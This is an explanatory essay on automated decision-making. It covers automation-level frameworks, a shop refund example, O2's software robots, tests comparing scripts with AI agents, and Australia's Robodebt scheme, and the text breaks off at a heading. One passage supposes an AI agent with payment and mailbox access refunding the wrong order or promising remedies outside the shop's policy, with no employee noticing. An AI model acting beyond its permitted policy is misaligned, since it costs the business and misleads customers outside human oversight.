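# From If-Then Rules to AI That Reads Documents and Takes Decisions

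## What is automated when a decision is automated

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that an employee would otherwise make, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, grant a benefit, refund a purchase or cancel a contract. Organisations have done this for decades. For most of that time, the software followed instructions that people had written in advance and could use only information that someone had already entered in the right fields. Since about 2023, organisations have also given letters, contracts, claims and emails to AI systems that interpret the text, assess the case and sometimes act on the result.

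The word "automation" covers both practices. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2003 design standard, defines it as a device or system doing by itself what a person used to do. The definition applies to each function separately. Handling a customer's letter involves several functions, and software can take over any of them while people keep the rest, so "the computer decided" may describe very different arrangements.

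### The basic terms

Rule-based automation is software that follows if-then instructions people wrote in advance, so the same input always gives the same output. Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, call such software deterministic and consider it suited to repetitive tasks in which designers can foresee and script every scenario. If the designers missed a scenario, the software may halt or wait for a person. A case that the automated process cannot handle and passes to a person is usually called an exception.

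Rules need structured data, which is information in fixed fields with predefined meanings, such as a delivery date or an amount in a database. Letters, contracts, emails and scans are unstructured, so a person or a program must interpret them before software can apply rules to them. For a long time, clerks did this and typed in the data.

A language model is an AI model trained on text that produces an answer to a prompt, which consists of a written instruction and the material supplied with it. A shop can write its refund policy into a prompt, where it may look exactly like a rule, but the model produces an answer to the text rather than running it as a program runs an if-then statement. A second run on the same prompt can produce a different answer. A wrong if-then rule causes a systematic error, one that recurs in every case of the same kind. A language model can make both systematic errors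 and errors that appear in some runs but not in others.

"AI agent" is the least settled of these terms. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard definition and notes that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition emphasises language models directing their own processes and tool use. A program that merely calls a tool and one that pursues an objective over many steps may both be called agents. For office work, it is useful to define an agent narrowly, as a language model that is connected to tools and chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A tool here is any software through which the model can do something, such as look up an order, send an email or make a payment.

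### One refund request, handled five ways

Suppose an online shop refunds faulty goods in full if the customer reports the fault within 30 days of delivery. A customer writes: "The kettle came with a cracked lid. We were away, so I only opened the box on Sunday. I'd like my money back, though if you can post me a new lid that would do." The kettle cost £45 and arrived 26 days ago.

In the oldest set-up, a clerk opens the email, finds the order, counts the days and notices the last half-sentence. The clerk posts a lid, which costs the shop a few pounds.

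The shop then replaces the mailbox with a web form that asks for an order number, a reason from a drop-down menu and a choice between refund and replacement. The software follows a rule: if the reason is "faulty" and no more than 30 days have passed since delivery, carry out the customer's choice. The customer now has to interpret what happened and turn it into structured data, and the form has no box for "a new lid would do". The customer picks "refund" and the software refunds £45. If the customer picks "changed my mind" by mistake, the software rejects the request, as it will for every other customer who makes the same mistake. In a sense, whoever wrote the rule decided this case months earlier, along with every other case of its kind.

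Customers dislike the form, so the shop reopens the mailbox and has a language model read the messages. The prompt instructs the model to return the order number, the reason and the desired remedy, and the shop applies the old rules to these fields. The model may attach a confidence score to each field, an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, and the shop can send messages with low scores to a clerk. For the kettle, the model returns "remedy: refund", which is a defensible reading of an email that mentions two remedies and costs the shop £45. The model's reading determined the outcome here, even though the model was only supposed to extract data and leave the decision to the rules. The rules are still deterministic, but the whole system is not, because the model may return different values on another run.

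A more cautious manager has the model recommend and a person approve. The model receives the email, the order record and the policy, then drafts the recommendation "Refund in full, fault reported on day 26." A clerk clicks to approve or reject it. This is called human review, which means that a person checks a machine's output before or after it takes effect. Its usefulness depends on what the clerk looks at. If the clerk sees the draft without the email, they cannot know that the customer would have accepted a lid. Even with both, they may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

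The last example is an agent with access to the mailbox, the order database, the stock list and the payment system, and a general instruction to resolve complaints within the policy. It might look up the order, ask for a photograph, check whether the warehouse has spare lids, post one, write to the customer and close the case. Nobody fixed that sequence beforehand. The agent may well serve this customer better than the form did. It may also refund the wrong order or promise a remedy that is not in the policy, and no employee will see the mistake unless the shop has arranged for someone to check.

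### Ten levels and four stages

Engineers wanted a way to grade such arrangements long before language models existed. The best-known scale goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators and sensors. The scale has ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that ignores the human. The table applies each level to the kettle and follows the wording in *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025), a textbook chapter on human-computer interaction.

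| Level | What the software does with the refund request |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the clerk decides unaided |
| 2 | Lists every possible remedy |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a refund or a new lid |
| 4 | Suggests one remedy, the refund |
| 5 | Pays the refund if the clerk approves |
| 6 | Pays at five o'clock unless the clerk objects before then |
| 7 | Pays, then informs the clerk |
| 8 | Pays, and informs the clerk only if the clerk asks |
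| 9 | Pays, and informs the clerk only if the software selects the case for notice |
| 10 | Decides and pays with no regard to the clerk |

The scale is useful for one purpose, specifying how far software may go before a person has a say. The FAA uses it this way when it advises designers to stop at level 4, where the software suggests a preferred option, for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. But the ten levels measure different things, and none of them covers reading the email. Levels 2 to 4 concern the number of options on the screen, levels 5 and 6 concern permission, and levels 7 to 10 differ only in who hears about the decision afterwards.

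In the refund example, the web form belongs at level 7 or above because it pays without asking anyone. The language model that interprets the email, compares it with the policy and drafts a recommendation belongs at level 4, or at level 5 if the clerk's click triggers the payment. Oddly, a drop-down menu with one if-then rule therefore ranks above a language model. This ranking is correct for the decision itself, but it leaves out everything that happened before the decision.

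Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer rates the level of automation separately for each. Hornbæk and colleagues explain that the four match a simple model of human information processing, in which people sense, perceive, decide and respond. In their examples, a radar that locks on to a target automates acquisition, and a program that extrapolates a trend from an industrial plant's sensor readings automates analysis. A route planner that avoids bad weather automates the choice, and machinery that executes the choice automates the action.

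The refund set-ups look like this when someone asks the question stage by stage:

| Set-up | Acquiring | Analysing | Choosing | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk |
| Web form with rules | Form | Customer, then rules | Rules | Software |
| Model extracts, rules decide | Software | Language model | Rules | Software |
| Model recommends, person approves | Software | Language model | Model proposes, clerk approves | Software or clerk |
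| Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

The web form and the extracting model have the same entries in the last two columns, so they get the same rating on the ten-level scale, but they fail differently. With the form, a wrong refund usually comes from a customer ticking the wrong box or from a badly written rule. With the model, it may come from a misread sentence, and to find out, the shop needs someone to compare the extracted fields with the emails. Averaging the four stages into a single score would not help either. A system that reads everything but makes no decisions could get the same average as one that pays refunds automatically without reading anything, even though only the second can lose money unattended.

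According to Hornbæk and colleagues, choice differs from analysis because it involves values. A system that chooses must make assumptions, open or hidden, about how good or bad different outcomes would be. For example, "The lid is cracked and this is day 26" is analysis, while "Keeping this customer is worth £45" belongs to the choice. The two are fairly easy to keep separate with structured data, but not with an email. As the field "remedy: refund" showed, interpreting an ambiguous sentence can have consequences that nobody has weighed.

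The four-stage model also came with advice on how much to automate. A designer should first consider how a given type and level of automation affects human performance, and then how reliable the automation is and what harm its outcomes could cause. Human performance comes first because, according to Parasuraman and colleagues, automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The clerk who used to read letters now reads drafts, which requires a different kind of attention. It is doubtful, however, that such models can predict how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a fellow critic of levels-of-automation research, complain of a gap between the predictions and what operators of complex systems do in practice. The stages are therefore safer to use for describing a system than for predicting how well its users will supervise it.

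### Control and automation on separate axes

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the more basic idea that human control and computer automation are opposite ends of a line. On this view, every step towards automation is a step away from control, and designers come to believe they must pick a point on the line. He counts his own writing among the textbooks that spread this idea, and he also finds it in the six levels for self-driving cars. In his view, splitting the task into four stages does not solve the problem, because full automation remains the implied goal at each stage. He notes that Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

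Shneiderman's alternative puts human control on one axis and automation on the other. Airbags and pacemakers combine high automation with low control, because nobody has time to intervene. Playing the piano combines high control with hardly any automation, because mastery is the point of doing it. Clocks and mousetraps are low on both. He wants more designers to aim for systems that are high on both, such as a surgical robot that lets a surgeon make finer cuts in hard-to-reach places. He also warns against too much automation or too much human control. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX trusted an automatic system so much that the manual did not describe it and pilots had no training in overriding it.

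The refund office illustrates his point. Suppose it has two screens, both at level 5. One shows "Refund £45" and an approve button. The other shows the email with the sentence about the lid highlighted, the relevant policy clause, and buttons to issue a refund, send a lid or ask the customer a question. The software does at least as much work behind the second screen, and the clerk has far more control. So the trade-off between automation and control that the single scale implies is not necessary.

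Shneiderman supports the argument that high control and high automation can go together with examples of good and bad design rather than measurements, and many of the good examples are devices with a single operator who wants a particular result, so it is unclear how widely it applies. A shop could combine the two on one refund request, but a refund office handles thousands, and every minute a clerk spends exercising control is a minute the shop hoped to save. To keep most of that saving, the shop would have to give close attention to only some of the requests.

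### Who executes and who orchestrates

The older schemes measure how much of a single task the machine does. An office process is a chain of tasks, and someone or something also has to determine which comes next. Dumas and colleagues therefore classify a process by who executes each step and who orchestrates the whole. A human, a rule-based system or an agent can fill either role. They draw this as a triangle, with a corner for each kind of actor filling both roles. A criminal investigation that detectives run and carry out themselves is at the human corner. Factory robots that weld and paint in a fixed order are at the rule-based corner. Agents that negotiate with suppliers and have the authority to close the deal are at the top corner.

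The mixed cases are the most interesting. A detective who uses software to search criminal records and an agent to look for patterns in digital evidence is still the orchestrator. In the refund example, rules orchestrate the process, and the model that extracts fields executes one step and cannot skip or add any. The agent with the mailbox is an orchestrator because it could choose whether to ask for a photograph. A company that says it has "put AI into refunds" could mean either arrangement, and the risks differ. A misreading by the extracting model can produce a wrong refund, whereas the agent can make any mistake its tools permit.

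Dumas and colleagues also describe recurring ways to divide the steps. Triage sends each case to whoever or whatever is suited to handle it. For example, an agent might answer simple enquiries, rules process billing disputes, and people handle sensitive complaints. In another pattern, an agent does the main work and a person gives final approval, as when a private bank's client executive signs off investment recommendations. In the reverse pattern, a person talks to a customer on the phone while an agent checks tone and compliance.

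This position paper offers no data on how these patterns perform. Its categories also blur at an important point, because a step counts as manual if a human is the main actor, even when a machine has filled in the data beforehand. A clerk who only approves a model's drafts is arguably the main actor and arguably not. The four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues describe that clerk's work more clearly than the word "manual" does.

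### Autonomy as a setting

A further difficulty is that Dumas and colleagues make autonomy part of the definition of an agent, which for them senses, decides and acts without needing human support or supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as separate from being an agent. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by the role that remains for the user.

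At level 1 the user is an operator. The clerk plans the work and asks the agent for a summary or a draft reply. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The clerk and the agent divide the tasks, and the clerk can edit the agent's work or take it over at any moment. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work and asks for the clerk's knowledge and preferences. The clerk can request changes but cannot take over. At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent contacts the clerk only when it is stuck or when an action is consequential, such as a refund above £100. At level 5 the user is an observer. The clerk can read a log but can intervene only with an emergency switch that stops everything.

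Feng and colleagues claim that the choice among these levels is a design decision, separate from capability, which is what a system can do when tested. They argue by illustration, describing how one imaginary agent would behave at all five levels if only the design of the interaction changed. The agent keeps the same model, tools, computer and request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022). A capable agent can run at a low level if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run at a high level on a small, well-bounded job. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of actions open to an agent. A program with only a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one with many powerful tools may constantly stop to ask its user.

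The claim seems right in the direction that matters most for organisations. Nothing in a model's test results obliges a shop to let it pay refunds unattended, and if the shop does so, a manager chose that. In the other direction the separation is less clean, and Feng and colleagues concede that capability can influence autonomy. Their own proposal for measuring autonomy shows how. A tester first runs the agent with no help, then adds approvals, then advice and so on, until the agent passes a set threshold, and the help it needed determines its level. But an agent may fail the unaided round because its designer made it stop and ask, or because it is not good enough to finish. The test gives both the same level. (The proposal belongs to a plan for certificates in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may run.)

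Shneiderman's complaint applies here too, at least in part, because the five roles again form a single scale, with less for the person to do at each step. He also rejects any idea of computers as collaborators. But Feng and colleagues insist that more autonomy does not simply make an agent better, and they worry that approvers will lose interest and approve everything.

The scheme defines the "user" as whoever makes the initial request. This leaves a gap in decisions about other people, which its examples do not show. In the kettle case, the user is the customer who wrote the email, not the clerk who might approve the payment or the manager who set the policy. With a research assistant on a personal computer, the same person usually makes the request, supervises the work and lives with the result. In an insurance company or a benefits office, these are different people, and a system can involve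 staff at every step while giving the claimant no say.

### Four questions for any system

Four questions cover most of the distinctions these schemes make, and readers can ask them about any automated decision without first agreeing on what an agent is.

Reading the letter or the claim means turning it into facts that a decision can use. An employee or a model may do this, or the customer may, as with the web form.

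If a decision follows from rules, the people who wrote the rules are among those who made it, and they made their part of it when they wrote them. If a model recommends a decision to a person with the formal power to make it, one has to know how often that person chooses differently to tell who decides.

Who acts? The practical test is whether money moves, or a letter goes out, when no employee does anything.

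The question of who reviews the decision needs the most detailed answer. That answer should include whether the check comes before or after the decision takes effect, whether it covers every case or a sample, whether the reviewer sees the original material or only the machine's account of it, and whether the reviewer has the time and authority to change the result.

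## Software robots in a phone company's back office

Robotic process automation (RPA) is rule-based automation that operates existing software through its screens. The robot is a program that logs in with its own user name and password, opens the windows a clerk would open, copies values from one field to another, presses the buttons and logs out. It follows a scripted decision tree to make each choice. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) calls this approach "outside-in" because the underlying systems stay as they are. For example, if a company's billing and stock systems aren't connected, building a connection would take developers time and money. An RPA program can instead read a number off one screen and type it into the other, as the clerk did.

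*Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes an early adopter of software robots, O2, the second-largest mobile operator in the United Kingdom. O2 had begun moving back-office work to a contractor in India in 2004, and by 2009 the equivalent of 375 full-time staff worked there and 50 in Britain. Monthly transactions had grown from about 400,000 to over a million, Indian wages were rising, and O2 had little work left to move. Wayne Butterfield, who ran the back office, wanted to halve the headcount and the response time.

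### A SIM swap, step by step

O2 tried the technique in 2010 on two simple, high-volume jobs. One was adding a pre-calculated credit to a customer's account. The other was the SIM swap, in which a customer gets a new SIM card but keeps the same number. Consultants from Blue Prism, the software's maker, configured the robot and finished the pilot within two weeks. The robot processed so many transactions so quickly that O2's security team took it for an intruder and traced it to Butterfield, who nearly lost his job.

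Lacity and colleagues do not print the script, so the table illustrates how one works with an invented example that is simpler than any real operator's.

| Step | What the script does | When it passes the case to a clerk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the next request from a queue and reads the phone number, the new card's serial number and the reason | A field is empty, or the reason is "other" |
| 2 | Logs in to the customer system and searches for the phone number | It finds no account, or two |
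| 3 | Compares the name and address on the request with those on the account | They differ |
| 4 | Checks the account for warnings | There is a fraud marker |
| 5 | Looks up the new serial number in the stock system | The card is already in use |
| 6 | Copies the serial number into the account and presses "confirm" | No confirmation appears within 30 seconds |
| 7 | Removes the temporary bar on the account and marks the request as done | The account has a second bar, for an unpaid bill |

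The script needs only structured data, so a customer or a shop assistant has already done the reading. The right-hand column shows the work that remains for people, some of it for good reason. Anyone who gets a victim's number moved to their own SIM card will receive the victim's calls and security codes, so a mismatch in step 3 should stop the process. But "St. Louis" and "Saint Louis" are also a mismatch unless someone has written a rule that treats them as equal. Lacity and colleagues use this example to show how much more explicit instructions for software have to be than instructions for staff.

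Real procedures have many more branches. Nigeria's telecoms regulator, the NCC, has separate procedures for a customer who still holds a working card, a customer who sends someone else, and a corporate line. It also has one for amputees who have lost their card, presumably because the usual procedure requires fingerprints.

### What O2 automated and what it reported

O2 first removed unnecessary work. Staff had been checking hundreds of thousands of orders to find the occasional one that had not gone out. The ordering process was by then 99.99 per cent accurate, so O2 dropped the check. It also stopped checking that bars had been removed after SIM swaps, once software was removing them. Eliminating and simplifying processes in this way cut the headcount by ten per cent. Dropping a check on software makes sense if the errors it used to catch were clerks' slips, but without the check, a rule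 that is wrong in every case could go unnoticed.

For automation, Butterfield wanted processes that were mature and rule-based, with a clear beginning and end. He then applied a simple test: automation had to save the work of at least three full-time employees. O2 knew to the second how long each process took, because its contractor's work-allocation system recorded it. Typical candidates took a clerk under four minutes and came up at least 1,000 times a week. A job of half an hour or more could also qualify at about thirty cases a day. (Multiplied out, 1,000 four-minute jobs a week or thirty half-hour jobs a day come to about two full-time posts, so these were rough guides.)

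Sudden peaks in work were another reason for using the software. When Apple changed the size of the SIM card in a new iPhone, O2 had less than six weeks to prepare. Butterfield told Computer Weekly that without the software he would have needed 60 extra full-time staff in India for three months.

By April 2015 O2 had automated 15 core processes, including SIM swaps, credit checks, order processing and transferring numbers between networks. According to Lacity and colleagues, more than 160 robots, each a single Blue Prism software licence, handled between 400,000 and 500,000 transactions a month, about 35 per cent of the back office's total. Three staff members built and maintained the scripts. Some requests that used to take days now took minutes, and calls from customers chasing a request fell by more than 80 per cent a year. The investment paid for itself in twelve months and returned between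 650 and 800 per cent over three years.

The headline percentage return is the company's own estimate, and Lacity and colleagues do not break down the costs and savings behind it. Most of the figures come from Butterfield, who had championed the project, and Blue Prism sponsored the research. The figures also vary between sources. Everest Group's *Practitioner Perspectives* (2015), a summary of an interview with Butterfield, gives 150 robots and around ten automated processes, while the case study, a month later, gives 160 and 15. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefonica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2016), the later journal version, puts the return at up to 200 per cent a year, or at most 600 per cent over three years. The figures therefore need some care, though none of this means the project failed.

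The comparison that persuaded O2 is also less clear than it looks. A second team automated SIM swaps with a business process management system, which connects to the logic inside the company's systems instead of working through their screens. This took three weeks, compared with two for the robot. Over three years, that system was forecast to bring no net benefit, and RPA nearly £1 million. Lacity and colleagues attribute the gap to staffing costs, because the rival system needed IT developers, while Butterfield could reassign people he already employed at no extra cost to his budget. However, their time was not free, because they had been improving other processes.

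The number of full-time posts saved was "in the hundreds", mostly at the Indian contractor. The contractor had 375 people on O2's back-office work in 2009 and about 250 in 2015. Lacity and colleagues estimate that growth would have pushed the number close to 500 without automation, so many of the saved posts had never been filled. O2 moved some of its British employees to other work. Lacity and colleagues do not report what happened to the people in India whose posts were cut. The contractor also kept nearly all of O2's email and web chat work, and about 900 of its staff worked for O2 in total.

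### Where the rules stop

The division between SIM swaps and email fits an older theory. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argue that computers replace workers in mental and manual tasks that can be done "by following explicit rules", and make workers more productive at problem-solving and complex communication. On this account, whether someone can write down a job's steps matters more than how much education the job requires.

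Often nobody can write down everything a clerk knows. Autor, in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, builds on a remark the philosopher Michael Polanyi made in 1966, "We can know more than we can tell". A driver's skill does not come from studying the theory of the car, and clerks likewise rely on knowledge that no manual contains. O2 discovered some of this knowledge when it took pre-orders for the iPhone. Some excited customers ordered several times, and the robot sent them several phones. A clerk would probably have guessed that one person wanted one phone, but nobody had thought to make that a rule. Butterfield said that even processes with apparently sufficient rules needed extra "common sense" rules once people were no longer involved. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a far more harmful case of a wrong rule applied at scale.

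The iPhone episode also shows that the limit on what a script can handle can change. Once the duplicate phones had gone out, O2 could state the missing rule, and a script could then apply it. A company could write rules for many exceptions like this, but it has to decide whether they are worth the trouble.

Suppose clerks handle 10,000 SIM swaps a month at four minutes each, and a basic script covers 8,000 of them, saving 533 hours a month. A rule for the most common exception, with 1,000 cases a month, saves another 67 hours. A rule for the next most common might cover 200 cases and save 13 hours, and a rule for a much rarer one might cover 20 cases and save 80 minutes. If each rule takes three working days to write and test, the rule for the most common exception saves that much time in about ten days, and the rule for the rarest takes about seventeen months to do so.

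Rare cases usually take longer to script because there are few past examples to learn from, and the person who knows how to handle them may be hard to find. *A Nascent Taxonomy* notes that developers who record the "happy path", the steps followed when nothing goes wrong, may overlook exceptional cases. Every new rule also has to work alongside the old ones. Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, and an eleventh doubles the number. Most combinations never occur or need no special treatment, but someone has to work out which ones do need it. Rare cases are also more likely to depend on information outside the fields, such as a letter from a solicitor.

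Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, describe a script that downloads patients' mammography and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website for a breast specialist in Brazil, who had been doing this by hand. The script takes the names of waiting patients from a spreadsheet, logs in once, searches for each patient, picks out the right scans by date and keyword, saves the reports and updates the spreadsheet. The titles on the website were unreliable, and letters for planned operations had names similar to the reports, so the developers added a second check on the text of each document. The website also delivered reports in different ways, so the script has four methods for saving them, which it tries in order until one works. If a report is missing or all four methods fail, the script records the problem for a person and moves on to the next.

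The script sometimes extracted the wrong part of a page because one method chose the largest frame, assuming it held the report. The developers found the cause in the logs, corrected the rule, and saw no more such errors. Once someone notices a systematic error in a script, one repair fixes it for all future cases.

Somebody also has to keep the scripts running when screens change or systems restart. Before 2021, the German company O2 Telefónica employed four people full-time to monitor and repair its robots, according to C TWO. C TWO sells software for managing robots, so it has a reason to emphasize the problem. Even so, a return calculated only from the clerks' hours saved would leave out this cost.

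O2's threshold of three posts reflects the same economics, applied to whole processes. Willcocks, Lacity and Craig (2015), in *Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging*, found a similar "automatable band" at an insurance-services company. The company made some miscalculations before discovering that automating processes outside this band brought little business value. The two studies have the same authors and sponsor, so the second only weakly confirms the first.

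Autor sees two ways to automate tasks whose rules nobody can state. One is to make the environment regular enough for an inflexible machine to handle. O2 did this by simplifying processes before automating them, and the shop in the kettle example did it with a web form. The other is machine learning, in which software infers the unstated rules from data. Language models use this second approach, and the question for an office is how they compare with scripts on work that scripts can already do.

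### Scripts and agents on the same tasks

In *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025) tested scripts and an AI agent on three standard practice tasks for RPA developers. They wrote the scripts in UiPath, a commercial RPA product. The agent was Anthropic's computer-use tool running Claude Sonnet 4, which looks at screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard. Times in the table are averages per run, and set-up time is measured up to the first successful attempt.

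| Task | Script: time and successes | Agent: time and successes | Set-up: script | Set-up: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy spreadsheet data into a web form whose layout keeps changing | 140 s, 10 of 10 | Failed its only run | 40 min | None successful |
| Watch a share price and report when it falls below $70 | 54 s, 10 of 10 | 110 s, 9 of 10 | 38 min | 10 min |
| Take dates, names and amounts from four invoices, partly from images | 20 s, 10 of 10 | 203 s, 6 of 10 | 240 min | 15 min |

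The scripts were clearly faster. The difference in reliability looks large on the invoices, but with ten runs each it is not statistically significant (p = 0.087). The agent's set-up times are impressive but come from one developer and one measurement per task. The developer spent about two of the four hours on the invoice script learning the text-recognition tool and correcting the format of its output. Short, general prompts led the agent to freeze, so Průcha and colleagues switched to numbered instructions that resembled a script in plain English.

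Supporters of agents expect them to cope better than scripts when screens change. In the form task, the agent found the right fields as they moved around, but the application froze before the job was finished. The script completed all ten runs because its developer knew the layout would change and could allow for it. An unannounced change would be a fairer test of whether agents cope better.

The set-up times and running costs give a rough estimate of when a script is worth writing. The invoice script took 225 minutes longer to set up than the prompt, which at an assumed $50 an hour is about $190. Each agent run cost $0.28. If the script costs nothing to run, it becomes cheaper than the agent after about 670 runs. If a clerk on $20 an hour also spends five minutes correcting each of the four in ten agent runs that fail, that falls to about 200 runs, not counting the time spent finding the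 failures. A process that runs 1,000 times a week would reach either figure within days, while a monthly report might never reach them.

Schulz and colleagues ran a larger test with real documents at the Brazilian clinic, using their script and an agent on the same 69 patients, twice, a week apart. The script made the right decision about which documents to download in 98.90 per cent of cases and the agent in 96.49 per cent. The script took 16 seconds per patient and cost $0.030 per report, against 207 seconds and $0.187 for the agent. At O2's volume of 450,000 transactions a month, the same difference in cost per report would come to about $70,000 a month.

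The script and the agent also made different kinds of error. The script found every required report in both rounds, and its five unwanted downloads had the cause already described. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, although the patients and instructions were the same, and Schulz and colleagues could not explain why. This is awkward for an office, because a successful trial is weaker evidence of later performance for an agent than for a script.

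Neither experiment is enough to judge what agents in general can do. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and the clinic's agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and cheap model. A stronger model may close the gap in accuracy. It would still have to interpret the screen again at each step, so the script's advantage in speed and cost should last longer where volumes are high, the data are structured and the screens rarely change.

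Offices can also combine agents with scripted automation. Schulz and colleagues used an agent to navigate the website and ordinary code to filter the scans, save the reports and detect duplicates. Many established RPA products now have building blocks that call an agent within a scripted process, for example to draft a reply to a customer or send a message to the right employee, according to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026).

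The obvious use for such a block is an exception that occurs 20 times a month and does not justify three days of a developer's time. At the clinic's price, an agent would handle all 20 for less than $4. But the practice tasks and the clinic's downloads were mostly routine work with known steps, so they provide little evidence about how well an agent handles a solicitor's letter or a suspicious SIM swap. Those are also the cases where a clerk relies most on knowledge that nobody has written down.

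## Australia's Robodebt: a wrong rule applied at scale

The Australian government used Robodebt, a rule-based system, between July 2015 and November 2019 to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits and demand the money back. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the most recent compensation, put the unlawful demands at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. Officials wrote the rule deliberately, unlike at O2, where customers received duplicate iPhones because nobody had thought to write one. Lawyers had questioned the Australian rule before the scheme began.

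### From a tax record to a debt

Australians on income-support benefits declare their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight falls as their earnings rise. The Social Security Act 1991 bases the entitlement on what the person actually earned in the fortnight, so that people get help when they are short of money. Employers separately report each employee's total pay to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), but they only have to say which financial year they paid it in.

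The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, had compared the two records for years. Robodebt turned a mismatch between them into a debt. The table simplifies the process described in the *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes.

| Step | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ATO's figure for a person differs from the income they declared to DHS | Tell the person to go online and explain |
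| 2 | The person gives details that account for the difference | Use those details |
| 3 | The person does not reply, cannot explain the difference or confirms the ATO's figure | Divide that figure evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer gave, often the whole year |
| 4 | The averaged income in a fortnight is more than the person could earn without losing benefit | Treat part or all of that fortnight's benefit as an overpayment |
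| 5 | The overpayments add up to a debt | Demand repayment, with a possible penalty of 10 per cent |
| 6 | The person is still on benefit | Deduct the debt from future payments |
| 7 | The person has left benefit | Require a repayment plan, and send debt collectors or take the person's tax refund if they do not respond |

The fault is in step 3. The ATO's figure was often what the person had earned that year, so they were right to confirm it. Nobody had warned them that the system would then spread that income over fortnights in which they had not worked.

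### A debt of A$5,850 from an honest declaration

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year and claims no benefit. Then her job ends. For the remaining 13 fortnights she earns nothing, truthfully declares nothing and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Suppose also that a recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that. (These rates are illustrative.)

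Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The rule divides this by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she had no job. It ignores the first A$100 and cuts her benefit by half of the remaining A$900, or A$450. She received A$500 a fortnight but, by this calculation, should have received A$50. Over 13 fortnights the calculated overpayment is A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty, although she owes nothing.

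The rule would give the correct result for some people. The next table compares her with two others who also earned A$26,000 in the year, received the same benefit in the second half and declared no income while receiving it.

| Earnings in the first 13 fortnights | Earnings in the last 13, on benefit | True debt | Debt under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$2,000 each | Nothing | Nil | A$5,850 |
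| A$1,000 each | A$1,000 each | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| Nothing | A$2,000 each | A$6,500 | A$5,850 |

If their employers give only the year, the software has identical data for all three and must produce the same answer. Better arithmetic would not separate the honest woman from the other two, because an annual total does not show when the money arrived. If her employer had entered the actual dates of the job, the rule would have placed all her earnings before she went on benefit, and she would have had no debt. Her debt therefore depended on how precisely her employer's payroll office had filled in a field for another purpose.

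Averaging works best for people with steady jobs, who are less likely to need benefits. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the practice for the Royal Commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that it is unlikely to be accurate for many people who do not work standard full-time hours. It is especially likely to be inaccurate for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

### The checks that disappeared

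Before Robodebt, DHS treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year its compliance officers reviewed the 20,000 or so files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more specific pay information. Officers sometimes averaged income, but in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the result reflected their earnings.

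Under Robodebt, DHS could act on the ATO's figure without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. Recipients had to disprove debts that DHS would previously have had to establish, sometimes for work done five years earlier. DHS's own website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. Some employers had since closed, and some people did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits.

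The designers also discouraged contact with staff, because the savings depended on keeping it low. They deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters. When the online system fully launched in September 2016, DHS began sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers used to review in a year.

In most cases the recipient was now the only person checking, and many recipients did not know this. If they did not respond, a debt could arise without anyone acting on the case. Letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped using. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of recipients had made contact, so DHS had reason to expect that averaging would become the normal method. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

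Automation was only part of the problem. In 2015 DHS also ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the ATO's figure if nobody replied. An employee who applies the averaging rule to the woman in the example also gets A$5,850. Earlier officers had protected people by collecting evidence about particular fortnights, and simply having an employee approve each debt would not have restored that protection.

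### The government's case and the lawyers' warnings

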